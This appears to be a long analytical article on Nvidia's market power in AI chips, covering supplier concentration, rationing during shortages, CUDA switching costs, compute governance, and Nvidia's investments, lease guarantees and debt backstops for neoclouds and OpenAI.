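- **High-bandwidth memory** has three suppliers. The largest has about 57% of the market, and the index is 4,174. Shares of 57%, 21.5% and 21.5% would give almost exactly that number.
- **Advanced packaging** is about 90% in TSMC's hands, for an index of 8,100.
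- **Lithography machines** for the finest circuits come only from ASML, so the index is at its maximum of 10,000.

About 92% of the world's most advanced logic chips come from Taiwan. Nvidia can't increase supply by paying ASML for more chipmaking machines, because it has no factories to put them in. It can only give TSMC and the memory makers a reason to order more machines and build more factories, then wait for them to do so.

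Suppliers could in principle use this position to raise prices or withhold goods. Akimitsu uses a standard result from economics to separate the two risks. When the price of an input rises by 1%, the cost of the product rises by 1% multiplied by the input's share of that cost. Epoch AI estimates that memory accounts for $2,900 of the $6,400 cost of making a B200, or 45%, so a 10% rise in memory prices would make the chip about 4.5% more expensive to produce.

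Nvidia can afford to pay more for memory. If the price of memory doubled, a B200 would cost $9,300 to make. At a selling price of $35,000, the gross margin on the chip would fall from 82% to 73%, still higher than most manufacturers' margins. A memory shortage does far more damage, because Nvidia loses a $35,000 sale for every $2,900 worth of memory it lacks. It therefore makes sense for Nvidia to overpay for memory, or commit to buying it years ahead, if that is necessary to get enough.

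TSMC makes chips for Google, Amazon and AMD as well as Nvidia, and their accelerators also use high-bandwidth memory. When Nvidia books capacity early, it secures its own production and leaves less for these rivals. Its suppliers' capacity therefore limits both how much Nvidia can sell and how quickly anyone else can replace it.

### What Nvidia has reserved

Nvidia has made $390 billion in supply commitments to secure these inputs. It added $111 billion of that in the latest quarter, almost as much as its revenue for the period. For October 2025, drops-154.pages.dev, a private wiki that summarises company filings, lists $50.3 billion of manufacturing, supply and capacity obligations. If the two figures cover the same kinds of commitments, the total grew nearly eightfold in a year in which sales doubled.

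The $279 billion in supply commitments that Nvidia reported in August consisted mainly of long-term contracts with the three memory makers, according to 정 (2026) in *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달"*. Shilov puts Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion, which leaves about $150 billion for customers.

Nvidia spent about $29 billion making its products in the October quarter. At that rate, $390 billion would pay for more than three years of production. Nvidia expects to grow, so it would presumably use up the supplies sooner. But if AI spending fell sharply, Nvidia would have ordered far more memory and packaging than it needed for the chips it could sell.

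Adding capacity is also slow, even for a company that can pay for it. On 17 November Nvidia announced that it was working with the packaging companies Amkor and SPIL to expand capacity, which could eventually make it a little less dependent on TSMC. It also signed an agreement with Kinsus, a Taiwanese maker of substrates, the small boards that connect a packaged chip to the rest of the machine. Kinsus plans to increase the capacity it dedicates to Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the current level. Production should begin in the second half of 2027, and the full addition is due in the third quarter of 2028.

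Gavin Baker, the investor who defended Nvidia's guarantees, estimates that Nvidia has reserved 70% to 80% of the industry's capacity. Nvidia's commitments cannot confirm his estimate, because they are in dollars and cover several years and several kinds of goods. Checking it would require knowing how many wafers, packages and memory stacks each supplier can make and how many of them it has promised to Nvidia. Until suppliers publish those numbers, Baker's figure is best treated as an informed guess by someone who invests in the industry.

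Nvidia has to arrange in 2026 for substrates that arrive in 2028, while its largest customers work on their own chips. A central bank can issue reserves without arranging supplies in advance, and it has no competitors. If demand for chips fell, Nvidia would still have up to $390 billion of orders to pay for, cancel or renegotiate, whereas a central bank can let reserves shrink without owing a supplier anything.

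## Theory and reported cases: how a shortage gives the seller power over buyers

Nvidia charges about four times what its products cost to make. Jensen Huang says the company doesn't raise prices when demand jumps, so in a shortage it has to decide who gets chips. Customers who want to switch to another supplier have to rewrite software and often replace network equipment. These are different kinds of power, and some will probably outlast the shortage.

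### A price far above cost

A seller that raises its price earns more on each chip but sells fewer of them. The elasticity of demand measures how many fewer: it is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. A seller that wants the most profit keeps raising its price until the extra money per chip no longer makes up for the lost sales. At that point

(price − marginal cost) ÷ price = 1 ÷ elasticity

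where marginal cost is the cost of making one more chip. Economists call the left-hand side the Lerner index.

At the price that maximizes profit, a seller's margin over marginal cost, as a share of price, equals 1 divided by the elasticity of demand. If Nvidia's gross margin of about 75% is roughly that margin, the elasticity is 1 ÷ 0.75, or about 1.33. Suppose Nvidia sells 100 chips for $100 each and they cost $25 each to make, for a profit of $7,500. If it raises the price by 1%, it earns $76 per chip but sells only 98.67, and its profit is $7,499, so $100 was already the best price. With an elasticity of 2, a cut to $99 would have raised sales to 102 and profit to $7,548. If customers had close alternatives and the elasticity were, say, 5, the seller could keep a margin of only 20%.

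The 1.33 is only a rough guide. Gross margin reflects the average cost of everything Nvidia sold in the quarter, including cables and switches, while the rule is based on the cost of making one more chip. An extra chip could cost much more than the average if Nvidia had to buy memory for it at short notice. Gross margin is also calculated before research costs are subtracted, so part of it pays for designing the next chip.

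The bigger problem is that the rule assumes the seller can make as many chips as it likes. A seller that is short of memory and packaging can't sell more by cutting its price, so it may keep a 75% margin even if its customers' price elasticity is above 1.33.

A margin as high as Nvidia's ought to attract competitors. In *Jensen Huang*, an interview from April 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that even a much worse rival chip could be a good deal, because Nvidia's margin is over 70%. Huang replied that the companies that help others build custom chips earn margins of about 65%. At margins of 70% and 65%, if both chips cost $30 to make, Nvidia's would sell for $100 and the custom chip for about $86, a much smaller saving than Nvidia's margin suggests. The 65% is Huang's own estimate, though, and he has an interest in making rivals look expensive.

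### Selling for less than buyers would pay

Suppose Nvidia has 100 chips to sell. At $40,000 each, buyers want exactly 100, so $40,000 is the market-clearing price. At $30,000 they want more than 100, so some buyers must go without.

| | Price of $40,000 | Price of $30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that buyers want | 100 | more than 100 |
| Chips that Nvidia sells | 100 | 100 |
| Nvidia's revenue | $4 million | $3 million |
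| Buyers' saving on the market-clearing price | $0 | $1 million |
| Who gets the chips | whoever pays | whomever Nvidia chooses |

By charging $30,000, Nvidia gives up $1 million and hands it to the customers it picks.

Huang says Nvidia does sell this way. When Patel asked whether chips go to the highest bidder, he answered, "We never do that." He called it bad business practice and said Nvidia sticks to the price it quoted: "If demand goes through the roof, so be it." But he has not always kept prices flat. Le Fil IA's *Nvidia garde la main sur l'attribution de ses puces aux clouds d'IA* (2026), a machine-written French news item, links to a report that server makers expected Nvidia's AI chip prices to rise by about 17%. In the example, that would raise the price to $35,100 and cut the buyers' saving from $1 million to $490,000. Nvidia could be honouring old quotes while charging more for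 new orders.

Huang's reason to turn down $1 million is that customers want a supplier they can depend on, which makes sense for buyers who plan data centres years ahead. There are also more self-interested reasons. A price of $40,000 would push more buyers towards Google's or AMD's chips, and a buyer that has paid to rewrite its software may not come back when Nvidia's prices fall. An auction would also favour the hyperscalers, which have the most cash and are designing chips of their own. Selling to neoclouds at $30,000 keeps more Nvidia-dependent customers in business.

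The lower price also gives buyers a reason to stay on good terms with Nvidia. A buyer who values a chip at $40,000 loses $10,000 for every chip Nvidia refuses to sell it at $30,000, but would lose nothing if the price were $40,000. Nvidia loses nothing by refusing, because another buyer in the queue will pay the same price. Buyers can work this out without Nvidia making a threat.

The $1 million figure assumes that every chip goes to a buyer who values it at $40,000 or more, or who can rent it out at rates that reflect that value. A research institute that values a chip at $32,000 and keeps it for its own use gains only $2,000 on it. Neoclouds buy chips to rent them out. When Nvidia favours a neocloud, it chooses who earns the rental profit, but the labs that pay the highest rents may end up using the chips anyway.

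Banks ration credit as well. The economists Joseph Stiglitz and Andrew Weiss showed in 1981 that a bank can earn less by raising its interest rate, because the safest borrowers drop out and the others take bigger risks. If 98% of borrowers repay at an interest rate of 6% and the rest pay nothing, the bank gets back $103.88 for every $100 it lends. If only 93% repay at 10%, it gets back $102.30. The bank earns more by charging 6% and turning people away, including some who would pay 10%.

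This doesn't explain why Nvidia would ration chips. A customer who pays for a chip and later goes bankrupt has still paid for it, so the risk of bankruptcy matters only where Nvidia has also financed the purchase. But the effect on buyers is much the same, because in both cases offering to pay more doesn't get them to the front of the queue.

A central bank usually lends at a set rate to any eligible bank with good enough collateral, so a sound bank doesn't need the governor's favour. Central banks mostly try to avoid choosing who gets funds, so the comparison with Nvidia is weak when people base it on Nvidia choosing who gets chips.

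### Leaving CUDA and Nvidia's networks

A company that moves its models off Nvidia's chips has to rewrite its kernels, the small programs that carry out each calculation on a chip, and find and fix whatever breaks. Huang told Patel that Nvidia can shift some of the calculation into the links between its chips, so software that relies on this needs more changes to run well elsewhere. A buyer who has ordered whole racks also can't easily replace the chips and keep the links.

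Most of the cost of moving to a rival's chips is the same whether a company uses a thousand chips or a million. Suppose that moving costs $200 million and the rival's chips do the same work for 20% less. A lab that spends $10 billion on chips would save $2 billion, so it should move. A start-up that spends $100 million would save only $20 million, so moving would leave it $180 million worse off. The break-even point is $1 billion of spending.

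The largest labs behave as this example predicts. Anthropic already divides its work between three kinds of chip, and Patel pointed out that OpenAI has its own software for writing kernels, which also works with other companies' accelerators. Huang called Anthropic "a unique instance, not a trend" and said that it accounted for all the growth in Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. He was later less confident in private. *‘I don’t even need you guys’* (Dina, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that he told his finance team that big cloud providers planned to use other chips.

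Huang said he lost Anthropic's business mainly because of funding. Anthropic needed billions of dollars early on, which Google and Amazon provided in return for Anthropic using their computing power. Nvidia wasn't ready to invest that much at the time, and Huang said he wouldn't make the same mistake again. An investor with enough money can evidently offset a lab's cost of switching, which gives Nvidia a reason to invest in labs itself.

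The hyperscalers could do more of their own work on chips they design themselves, but they also rent chips to thousands of other companies. According to Huang, most of the Nvidia chips at Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle serve outside customers. As long as those customers' code needs CUDA and the smaller ones can't afford to switch, the cloud companies have to keep buying Nvidia chips for them.

Nvidia also sends its engineers to work with the labs. Huang said the engineers often double the speed of a lab's software, which for the lab is like getting twice as many chips. A lab that left Nvidia would lose this help.

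AI might make switching cheaper. Patel argued that AI models are getting especially good at tasks where a computer can check the answer, and writing a fast kernel is such a task. If the cost of switching fell from $200 million to $20 million, the break-even point would fall to $100 million of spending, and many more companies could leave Nvidia. Huang replied that Nvidia uses AI to write kernels too, so rivals' chips would not necessarily catch up. But the start-up in the example only needs kernels good enough to keep most of the 20% saving.

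### Who got chips

Neoclouds are the buyers who most clearly owe their position to Nvidia. Huang told Patel that CoreWeave would not exist without Nvidia's help, and that Nscale and Nebius would not be where they are. But he rejected Patel's suggestion that Nvidia had divided scarce chips among CoreWeave, Crusoe and Lambda to ensure such companies survived. He said Nvidia collects forecasts, waits for a purchase order and then supplies customers "first in, first out", though it may serve someone else first if a customer's data centre isn't ready.

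Huang's two statements are compatible if Nvidia helped the neoclouds mainly with money and expertise. More recently, CoreWeave and Nebius were among the first to receive Vera Rubin. This may be because Nvidia favours neoclouds, or because the two companies ordered early and had buildings ready. Outsiders would need the date of each order and delivery to know which.

The same interview contains better evidence against a simple queue. While arguing about sales to China, Huang said that Nvidia makes sure American labs hear about its new technology first and get the first chance to buy it. If Nvidia chooses which buyers to tell first, it also influences the order in which they can buy.

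Larry Ellison, the co-founder of the software and cloud company Oracle, told analysts in September 2024 that he and Elon Musk had taken Huang to dinner at Nobu in Palo Alto and begged him for GPUs. Fortune (2024) quotes him as saying, "Please take our money". Huang says that the dinner was wonderful, but that nobody begged and the two men "just had to place an order".

Ellison was speaking to analysts and had good reason to make Oracle's demand for chips sound enormous. Huang had an equally good reason to deny that chips depended on dinners. Whose account of the dinner is right matters less than what happened to Oracle. Fortune (2025) describes Oracle as a cloud company that trailed its rivals until Ellison courted Huang and secured a large stock of Nvidia's best GPUs. It credits those chips with putting Oracle in a position to sign a $300 billion deal to supply OpenAI. That is probably too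 simple, since Oracle also needed land, power and credit, but a company can't become a large AI cloud provider without chips, however much money it has.

Oracle then had to ration chips itself. It supplied the GPUs for the first version of Grok, the AI model made by Musk's company xAI. The Stack's *Larry Ellison* reports that xAI wanted "a lot more GPUs than we gave them". The supply of a lab that rents its chips can therefore depend first on how many Nvidia sells to the cloud company, and then on how many the cloud company allocates to the lab.

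Even Nvidia's own researchers have been short of chips. In *Even Nvidia’s own research teams can’t get enough GPUs* (Goldman, 2026), Bryan Catanzaro, who leads a research division at Nvidia, said that one of his main jobs was finding more computing power for his teams. When he asked for chips, Huang would apologise and tell him that "those are sold". This is some of the best evidence that the shortage was real in April 2026, because Nvidia had little to gain by denying chips to its own researchers. It also fits Huang's account that Nvidia puts orders first. If a customer is waiting to pay more than $30,000 for a GPU, Nvidia loses that sale by keeping the chip for itself.

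But Catanzaro said that Nemotron, the family of open models his teams build, had received more support once people inside Nvidia understood how important it was to the company. If strategic value, and not only place in line, affects who gets chips inside Nvidia, it probably sometimes affects which outside customers get them too.

### Fear of delays

The most serious allegation is that Nvidia has punished customers by delaying their orders. In February 2024 Jonathan Ross, then head of the rival chip company Groq, told the Wall Street Journal that many potential customers would deny having met him if Nvidia found out. He said they had to pay Nvidia a year ahead and feared that it would deliver their chips late if it learned of the meetings. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's AI customers are scared to be seen courting other AI chipmakers* relays his account.

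TechPowerUp (2024) reported that Scott Herkelman, a former AMD executive who had earlier worked at Nvidia, called Nvidia "the GPU cartel." He claimed that the company had learned not to put such things in writing and said, "They just don't ship after a customer has ordered."

Nvidia denies the allegations, btw.media reports. Huang told an analyst that he tried to be fair and avoided selling to companies that wouldn't use the chips immediately. He also said he would introduce waiting customers to cloud companies that could rent them chips in the meantime. This presumably helped the customers, but it also meant Nvidia could steer them towards clouds that ran on its chips.

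Neither accuser was neutral, since Ross was competing with Nvidia and Herkelman had spent years at its main rival. Tom's Hardware noted that it was unclear whether anyone had proof or would dare to produce it. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology in December 2025, according to a news report cited by US senators Warren and Blumenthal in a letter to Nvidia about the deal. Sacra's *Groq's differentiation threatened by Nvidia* reports that Nvidia also hired Ross. He now has little reason to repeat his claim, though that doesn't make it less likely to be true.

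Nvidia's treatment of its largest customers is some evidence against retaliation. Google and Amazon have openly built competing chips for years, and Google was still among the first to receive Vera Rubin. However, these are the customers Nvidia would lose the most by offending. A small company with one order and a loan to repay has much more to fear from a delay, and nobody has published delivery records for small companies. Because Huang's rules let Nvidia skip a customer that isn't ready, a punishment could look exactly like ordinary scheduling. If buyers believe that Nvidia punishes disloyalty, some will avoid its rivals even if Nvidia has never punished anyone.

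Huang himself gave them a reason to believe it at a meeting in Berlin in October 2026, where he told the heads of several neoclouds to charge more and get their customers to pay upfront. Two executives who heard him and one who was briefed on his remarks told the Journal that he then said, "I could just give all this capacity to Elon!" He may have been joking or frustrated, but a supplier that really worked on "first in, first out" couldn't make that threat, because the capacity would belong to whoever had ordered it.

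### When chips stop being scarce

Nvidia's power to choose among buyers depends on the gap between its price and the market-clearing price. If demand fell until buyers wanted only 100 chips at $30,000, the $1 million and the queue would both disappear. If demand fell further, Nvidia would have to compete for buyers.

There were signs of this by late 2026. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply. Dina writes that when the big cloud companies planned to use other chips, Nvidia was left with more wafers and memory than it needed. But around the same time, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* relayed a report that Nvidia could supply only about $700 million of the RTX Pro 5500 chips that Chinese buyers wanted. Both could be accurate, since a shortage of one product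 doesn't rule out a surplus of another.

Tangermann (2026), in *Jensen Huang Was Allegedly Making Graphics Cards Hard to Obtain on Purpose*, reports speculation that Nvidia kept chips scarce to keep prices high. This differs from playing favourites in a shortage, where the seller charges too little and buyers have to queue. A seller that holds back supply charges as much as it can get, so there is no queue, only customers who can't afford the product. The reports that big cloud companies found Nvidia's chips too expensive while its materials piled up fit high prices better than rationing, but they don't show that Nvidia held chips back on purpose. It may have ordered too much and been slow to cut its prices.

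Nvidia's choice of customers still matters in a glut. The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia* says that Huang has always closely watched how Nvidia divides chips among cloud companies, and that fears of a glut make this more important. According to Le Fil IA's summary of the article, he needs cloud companies that will stay loyal to Nvidia instead of turning to AMD or Google. In a glut Nvidia needs the neoclouds to buy its chips, which is the reverse of what Huang told them in Berlin.

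Huang told Patel that no bottleneck in chip supply lasts more than two or three years. If he is right, Nvidia's power to choose among buyers won't last much longer than that in any one shortage. The difficulty of leaving CUDA could last longer, because customers add to their CUDA code every year.

### Chips as a way to govern AI

Sastry and colleagues argued in a 2024 paper that governments could govern AI through its computing power, or compute. Developers also need data and algorithms, but anyone can copy those, and they are very hard to take back. Chips are physical objects, and the paper names four properties that make them easier to control.

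- They are **detectable**, because training a large model takes thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power.
- They are **excludable**, meaning that a seller or a government can keep someone from getting them.
- They are **quantifiable**: an inspector can count chips and work out how much computing they can do.
- Their **supply chain is concentrated**, with a few companies in control of steps such as design and the making of the finest circuits.

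Sastry and colleagues describe what policymakers could do, using the word broadly enough to include decision-makers at AI companies. Nvidia already has some of the powers they describe. It sees forecasts and orders before most data centres exist, and it can turn buyers away. In July 2026, *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* (Morales, 2026) relayed a report that Nvidia, under pressure from Washington to stop smuggling, had cut its list of approved buyers and sent inspectors to check that customers were genuine.

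Nvidia's control is weaker once it has sold a chip. A cloud company can rent the chip to a lab that Nvidia would have refused, and Nvidia may never know. To exclude a developer completely, Nvidia would need the help of every cloud company with chips to spare, including those that use Google's or Amazon's chips.

The paper lists several limits, of which better algorithms are probably the most important. Controlling chips is less useful when an algorithm needs fewer of them for the same result. Huang made a similar argument to Patel in 2026, saying that finer manufacturing improves chips by about 25% a year while better algorithms can bring tenfold gains. He also said that Anthropic had trained Claude Mythos, a model it held back because of its hacking ability, on a "fairly mundane" amount of computing power. Huang was arguing for the right to sell chips to China, so it helped his case to say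 that chips matter less.

Patel answered that developers with more computing power still reach a given capability first. Suppose that better algorithms halve the number of chips needed for a given model every year, and that Nvidia supplies 8,000 chips to one lab and 1,000 to another. After three years, the smaller lab can train the model that the larger lab can train today. But the larger lab can use the same algorithms on its 8,000 chips to train a much better model and run many more copies of it, which Patel thought mattered a great deal for hacking. Better algorithms shorten the delay that a chip seller can impose, but they don't make the two labs equal.

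Greater efficiency does not necessarily reduce the demand for chips. Catanzaro told Goldman that when a technology becomes more efficient, people find new uses for it and often want more of it, an effect known as the Jevons paradox. The shortage had pushed his teams to make Nemotron run on fewer GPUs, but they still wanted more GPUs.

Using other chips is a more direct way around Nvidia. In April 2026, days before Huang's interview, Anthropic announced a deal with Google and Broadcom for several gigawatts of TPUs, according to Patel. A buyer cut off from Nvidia can also use a larger number of weaker chips. If each chip does a third of the work, the buyer needs three times as many and a lot more electricity, which Huang said China has in abundance. This costs more and takes time, so Nvidia can delay a well-funded developer but cannot stop it. Sastry and colleagues' argument applies better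 to governments, which can restrict all chipmakers at once, than to a single company with competitors.

### Influence over what developers build

Sastry and colleagues define allocation as the power to influence "which AI systems are built, when, and by whom". Nvidia clearly influences who builds and when, because a cloud company that gets chips a year late may lose its customers to one that got them on time. It also influences the cost of building. If a small lab has no alternative, Nvidia can influence whether it builds, when, and at what cost. By contrast, Nvidia's influence on Google is mostly over how much computing power Google can rent to others.

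There is little evidence that Nvidia uses this power to shape the models themselves. No reported case involves a customer having to change a model, drop a research project or meet a safety standard to get chips. Huang told Patel that Nvidia doesn't pick winners and that when it invests in one AI lab it invests in all of them. Supply contracts are private, so such terms could exist without outsiders knowing. But they would be hard to keep secret for long, because labs compete fiercely and their staff often talk to journalists.

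Nvidia sets or seeks terms on hardware, pricing and timing, but none of these terms dictates what an AI model may do. SoftBank's Ohio campus for OpenAI will use only Nvidia's computers. Huang's demand in Berlin was about how neoclouds charge their customers. His preference for buyers who will use their chips right away affects when they build. A bank might ask similar things of a borrower.

Nvidia's indirect influence is harder to dismiss. When its engineers make a lab's software run twice as fast, they do so for designs that suit Nvidia's chips, which gives researchers a reason to prefer those designs. According to Goldman, Nvidia also gives away its Nemotron models to keep developers on its hardware and software. Developers who start from a free Nvidia model aren't forced to build for Nvidia's chips, but what they build will probably run best on them.

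The closest thing to a counterexample is Nvidia's agreement, announced in November 2026, to buy Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. secwatch.observer describes the deal as so far only an agreement. If it goes through, Nvidia could decide which models the platform hosts and recommends. That would give Nvidia influence over what people build, but it would have bought that influence with its profits and would keep it even if chips became plentiful.

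## Accounts and contracts: Nvidia as investor, lender and guarantor

By late August 2026 Nvidia owned $99 billion of shares in other companies and had promised up to about $190 billion more, mostly to support its own customers. The guarantees among those promises may never cost Nvidia anything if AI demand stays strong, but many of them could come due at about the same time if demand collapses.

### Shares in customers

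The Wall Street Journal has counted at least 293 Nvidia deals since 2023 and puts the company's portfolio above $100 billion, including more than $48 billion in eight listed companies on 30 September 2026. Nvidia (2026) valued its shareholdings at $99 billion on 26 July, up from $40 billion six months earlier. The July total included $47.7 billion in listed companies, $47.9 billion in private ones and $3.3 billion in firms that finance infrastructure. Over those six months, Nvidia bought $42.4 billion of shares, sold $7.2 billion and gained $23.7 billion from rising prices. It had bought only $1.2 billion in the same half of the previous year.

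Those gains were mostly on paper and made up about a sixth of Nvidia's pre-tax profit for the half-year. Nvidia carries most private holdings at what it paid, then adjusts the value when someone trades the same company's shares at a different price. A stake in a start-up can therefore stay on the books at the price of the last funding round for some time, unless Nvidia decides to write it down. By July, Nvidia had recorded $9.1 billion of paper gains and $250 million of losses on the private holdings it still owned.

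When Nvidia buys newly issued shares in a customer, the customer gets money it never has to repay and Nvidia gets part of the company. In *Nvidia looked invincible. Now it's showing cracks*, Tully (2025) described how this would work under Nvidia's plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. For each $10 billion from Nvidia, OpenAI would find another $40 billion and spend about $30 billion of the combined $50 billion on Nvidia chips. At a gross margin of 75%, Nvidia would make about $22.5 billion on those chips before research and other costs, more than twice its investment, and would still own the shares.

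The other $40 billion would have been harder to fund. OpenAI had lost $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025 on revenue of $4.3 billion, so it would probably have had to borrow most of it. At that point Nvidia had not offered to guarantee OpenAI's debts.

Nvidia had not completed the $100 billion plan by July 2026, since its shares in all companies together were worth less than that. It had not firmly promised the rest either, because its outstanding commitments to invest totaled $25 billion across all companies and were conditional. The quarterly report doesn't give the size of its OpenAI stake, so it is unclear how much of the $100 billion Nvidia had invested. By August, its largest disclosed promise on OpenAI's behalf was a guarantee of rent and power payments, a kind of support it had withheld a year earlier.

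Nvidia also extends credit by giving some customers longer to pay. Payment is normally due shortly after delivery, but customers with investment-grade credit ratings can get between 90 days and a year when they are building large data centres. On 26 July, customers owed Nvidia $63.1 billion, or about 60 days of sales, up from about 51 days in January. Five direct customers owed 70% of that amount. Nvidia gets its cash later under the longer terms, but they probably carry less risk than its other support because the buyers who receive them are unlikely to default.

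### Promises to buy unused capacity

In September 2025 Nvidia agreed to buy $6.3 billion of computing capacity from CoreWeave if CoreWeave could not rent it to anyone else. Nick Del Deo, an analyst at MoffettNathanson, told Tully that this was "like cosigning on a loan". Nvidia also supplied CoreWeave's chips and owned more than 6% of the company.

If Microsoft signs a contract with CoreWeave, lenders can be fairly sure that it will pay. But CoreWeave also wanted to rent computing power to AI companies with no credit rating, and it had to pay more than 8% on bank loans for part of its work for OpenAI. Nvidia's promise to act as a reserve customer meant that CoreWeave could take on younger labs such as Mistral and Cohere without its lenders relying solely on those labs for repayment.

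In 2026 Nvidia turned this into a programme for several neoclouds. Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026) explain the terms in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity*, written for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data and advice to lenders in this market. The neocloud buys Nvidia's equipment, and Nvidia agrees to rent the computing power at set prices for about six years. The neocloud can replace Nvidia with a higher-paying customer at any time. In return, Nvidia takes a share of any rent above the guaranteed price.

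In SemiAnalysis's example, the guaranteed price in the first year is $3.68 an hour for each GPU, and Nvidia gets 40% of anything above that. If a customer pays $6.75 an hour, the neocloud keeps the first $3.68 and 60% of the remaining $3.07, for a total of $5.52, and Nvidia gets $1.23. The table applies the same terms to two worse markets.

| Market rent per GPU-hour | Neocloud receives | Nvidia's gain or loss |
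|---|---|---|
| $6.75 | $5.52 | gains $1.23 |
| $3.00 | $3.68 | loses $0.68 if it rents the GPU out again |
| no customers | $3.68 | loses $3.68 unless it can use the GPU itself |

In this example, the guaranteed price falls over time and averages $2.36 over the six years. SemiAnalysis thinks most neoclouds will negotiate a higher guaranteed price.

The programme mainly protects lenders. According to Nishball and colleagues, banks decide how much to lend as if Nvidia were the only customer. They want income in that case to be at least 1.3 times the debt payments, which usually allows a loan of 70% to 80% of the equipment's value. The neocloud's owners would earn roughly nothing in that case. If they rent to others for a year at a time, they earn 25.4% a year in SemiAnalysis's model, compared with 40.7% for the same business without the guarantee and its revenue share. But few neoclouds could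 get financing without a guarantee.

A strong backer can lower a company's borrowing costs considerably. CoreWeave paid 5.9% on a loan backed by Meta and about 10% on its ordinary five-year bonds. SemiAnalysis expects rates on the first loans backed by Nvidia to fall between the two. In its model, a rise in borrowing costs from 5.62% to 10% cuts a neocloud's pre-tax margin from 14.8% to 5.4%.

Nvidia had made $36 billion of these commitments by July 2026. No payments could fall due before its 2028 financial year, which begins in February 2027, and the most it could owe in any one year before 2032 was about $8 billion. Nvidia could use some of the capacity itself, as it had already agreed to buy $29 billion of cloud services for its own research and software, but it warned investors that it might be unable to use or resell everything it had promised to buy.

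### The Ohio guarantee

Nvidia's largest single promise concerns a campus in Pike County, Ohio, where SB Energy will lease data centres to OpenAI for 20 years. In August 2026 Nvidia guaranteed parts of OpenAI's rent and power payments there, up to $105 billion. The guarantees cover about 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment in nine phases, and each generally takes effect when its lease begins. Nvidia expects the first phase to be ready in its 2029 financial year, which starts in early 2028, so an OpenAI bankruptcy in 2027 would probably not trigger the full $105 billion.

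The model contract that Nvidia published with its August accounts describes what happens if OpenAI becomes insolvent, or if it stops paying and the landlord intends to end the lease. Nvidia first gets time to check that this has happened. It can then choose among several options:

- take over the lease, or name another company to do so;
- have the landlord look for a new tenant;
- have the landlord put the site up for sale;
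- let the lease end;
- postpone the choice for up to a year while it covers certain payments.

If the landlord still has a loss after a sale, for example, Nvidia pays a "covered loss amount" up to the cap. The tenant is formally an OpenAI affiliate, and the landlord must also seek payment from that affiliate's parent company, apparently OpenAI itself, and from any insurance. OpenAI has agreed to repay Nvidia for certain losses, but that promise is worth little if OpenAI is bankrupt.

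The first option makes the $105 billion guarantee less risky than it sounds. If OpenAI failed while other labs were still short of computing power, Nvidia could move one of them into the buildings and might lose very little. Nvidia would lose the most if OpenAI failed and nobody else wanted the buildings.

In exchange, the campus will use only Nvidia's AI systems, with limited exceptions. Nvidia can also choose to support another 3.8 gigawatts as the site grows. At the same $24.7 billion per gigawatt, that would add about $94 billion. The guarantees end early if OpenAI earns a high enough credit rating.

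According to one clause, the landlord agreed to the lease "if and only if" Nvidia signed the guarantee. This is some evidence that Nvidia's help leads to projects that would not otherwise happen. It doesn't prove that the campus depended on Nvidia, because lawyers often write such clauses to make a contract easier to enforce. But it is better evidence than most commentary offers, because OpenAI did not yet have the credit rating that would end the guarantee, which gave the landlord at least one obvious reason to insist on it.

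Nvidia has two smaller commitments of this kind. It guarantees up to $3.5 billion of lease payments for some neoclouds, which have set aside $712 million to reduce Nvidia's risk. It has also signed about $20 billion of data-centre leases itself, each for around 15 years, and expects to pass them on to other companies. Until it does, Nvidia is the tenant and owes rent from the start of each lease.

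### The $500 billion plan

The August memorandums with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR are for more than $500 billion, almost none of which is supposed to come from Nvidia. Roytburg (2026) describes the financing in *Nvidia found a new way to keep the AI boom funded*. A separate company raises money and buys GPUs and data-centre equipment. An AI company leases the equipment or commits to using it, and the separate company borrows against the AI company's payments. The investment firms arrange the debt and place it with investors, mostly insurers and retirement funds, which want investments that pay out over decades.

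Nvidia may cover up to 25% of the value of some projects if used chips turn out to be worth less than lenders expected. If it offered this support for the whole $500 billion, its maximum cost would be $125 billion, more than the cap on the Ohio guarantee. But Nvidia describes the support as optional and says the investment firms will judge the projects independently.

The investment firms had not committed to the $500 billion either. Memoranda of understanding record what the parties hope to do, and Nvidia told investors that these "may not lead to definitive agreements". The $500 billion was therefore a target for money to be raised from others when Huang announced it. Even Nvidia's willingness to use the 25% could change with its leadership, a risk investors had reason to consider when Huang resigned in November.

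Vivek Arya of Bank of America thinks chips are unusually good collateral, because a lender can move them to another operator and improvements to CUDA can extend their useful lives. His argument is more reassuring when one neocloud fails through bad management than when other operators also have too many chips. Ben Thompson, the Stratechery writer who called the guarantees a kind of price cut, worries about the risk to insurers and pension funds. They hold money for people who mostly want it to be safe, whereas venture capitalists expect many of their investments to fail.

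### How a guarantee cuts the price

Suppose a neocloud borrows $10 billion to buy chips. It has a 5% chance of defaulting each year, and a default would cost the lender half of the loan. The lender's expected loss is

$10 billion × 5% × 50% = $250 million a year.

If the lender wants to earn 5% after such losses, it has to charge about 7.5% interest.

Now suppose Nvidia agrees to bear the first losses, up to 25% of the loan. A default still causes a loss of $5 billion, but Nvidia pays $2.5 billion of it. The lender's expected loss falls to

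$10 billion × 5% × 25% = $125 million a year,

and it can charge about 6.25%. If competition makes the lender pass on the whole saving, the neocloud pays $125 million less interest a year. Nvidia takes on an expected cost of the same size. The guarantee hasn't made a default less likely, except perhaps slightly, because the neocloud has less interest to pay. It has mostly moved half of the expected loss from the lender to the company that sold the chips.

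This resembles a discount. Suppose the neocloud buys $12.5 billion of equipment, borrows 80% of the price and repays $2 billion of the loan each year. It pays interest on $10 billion in the first year, $8 billion in the second, and so on down to $2 billion in the fifth. A rate 1.25 percentage points lower saves it $375 million in total, or 3% of the equipment's price. Nvidia could have helped it just as much by charging 3% less.

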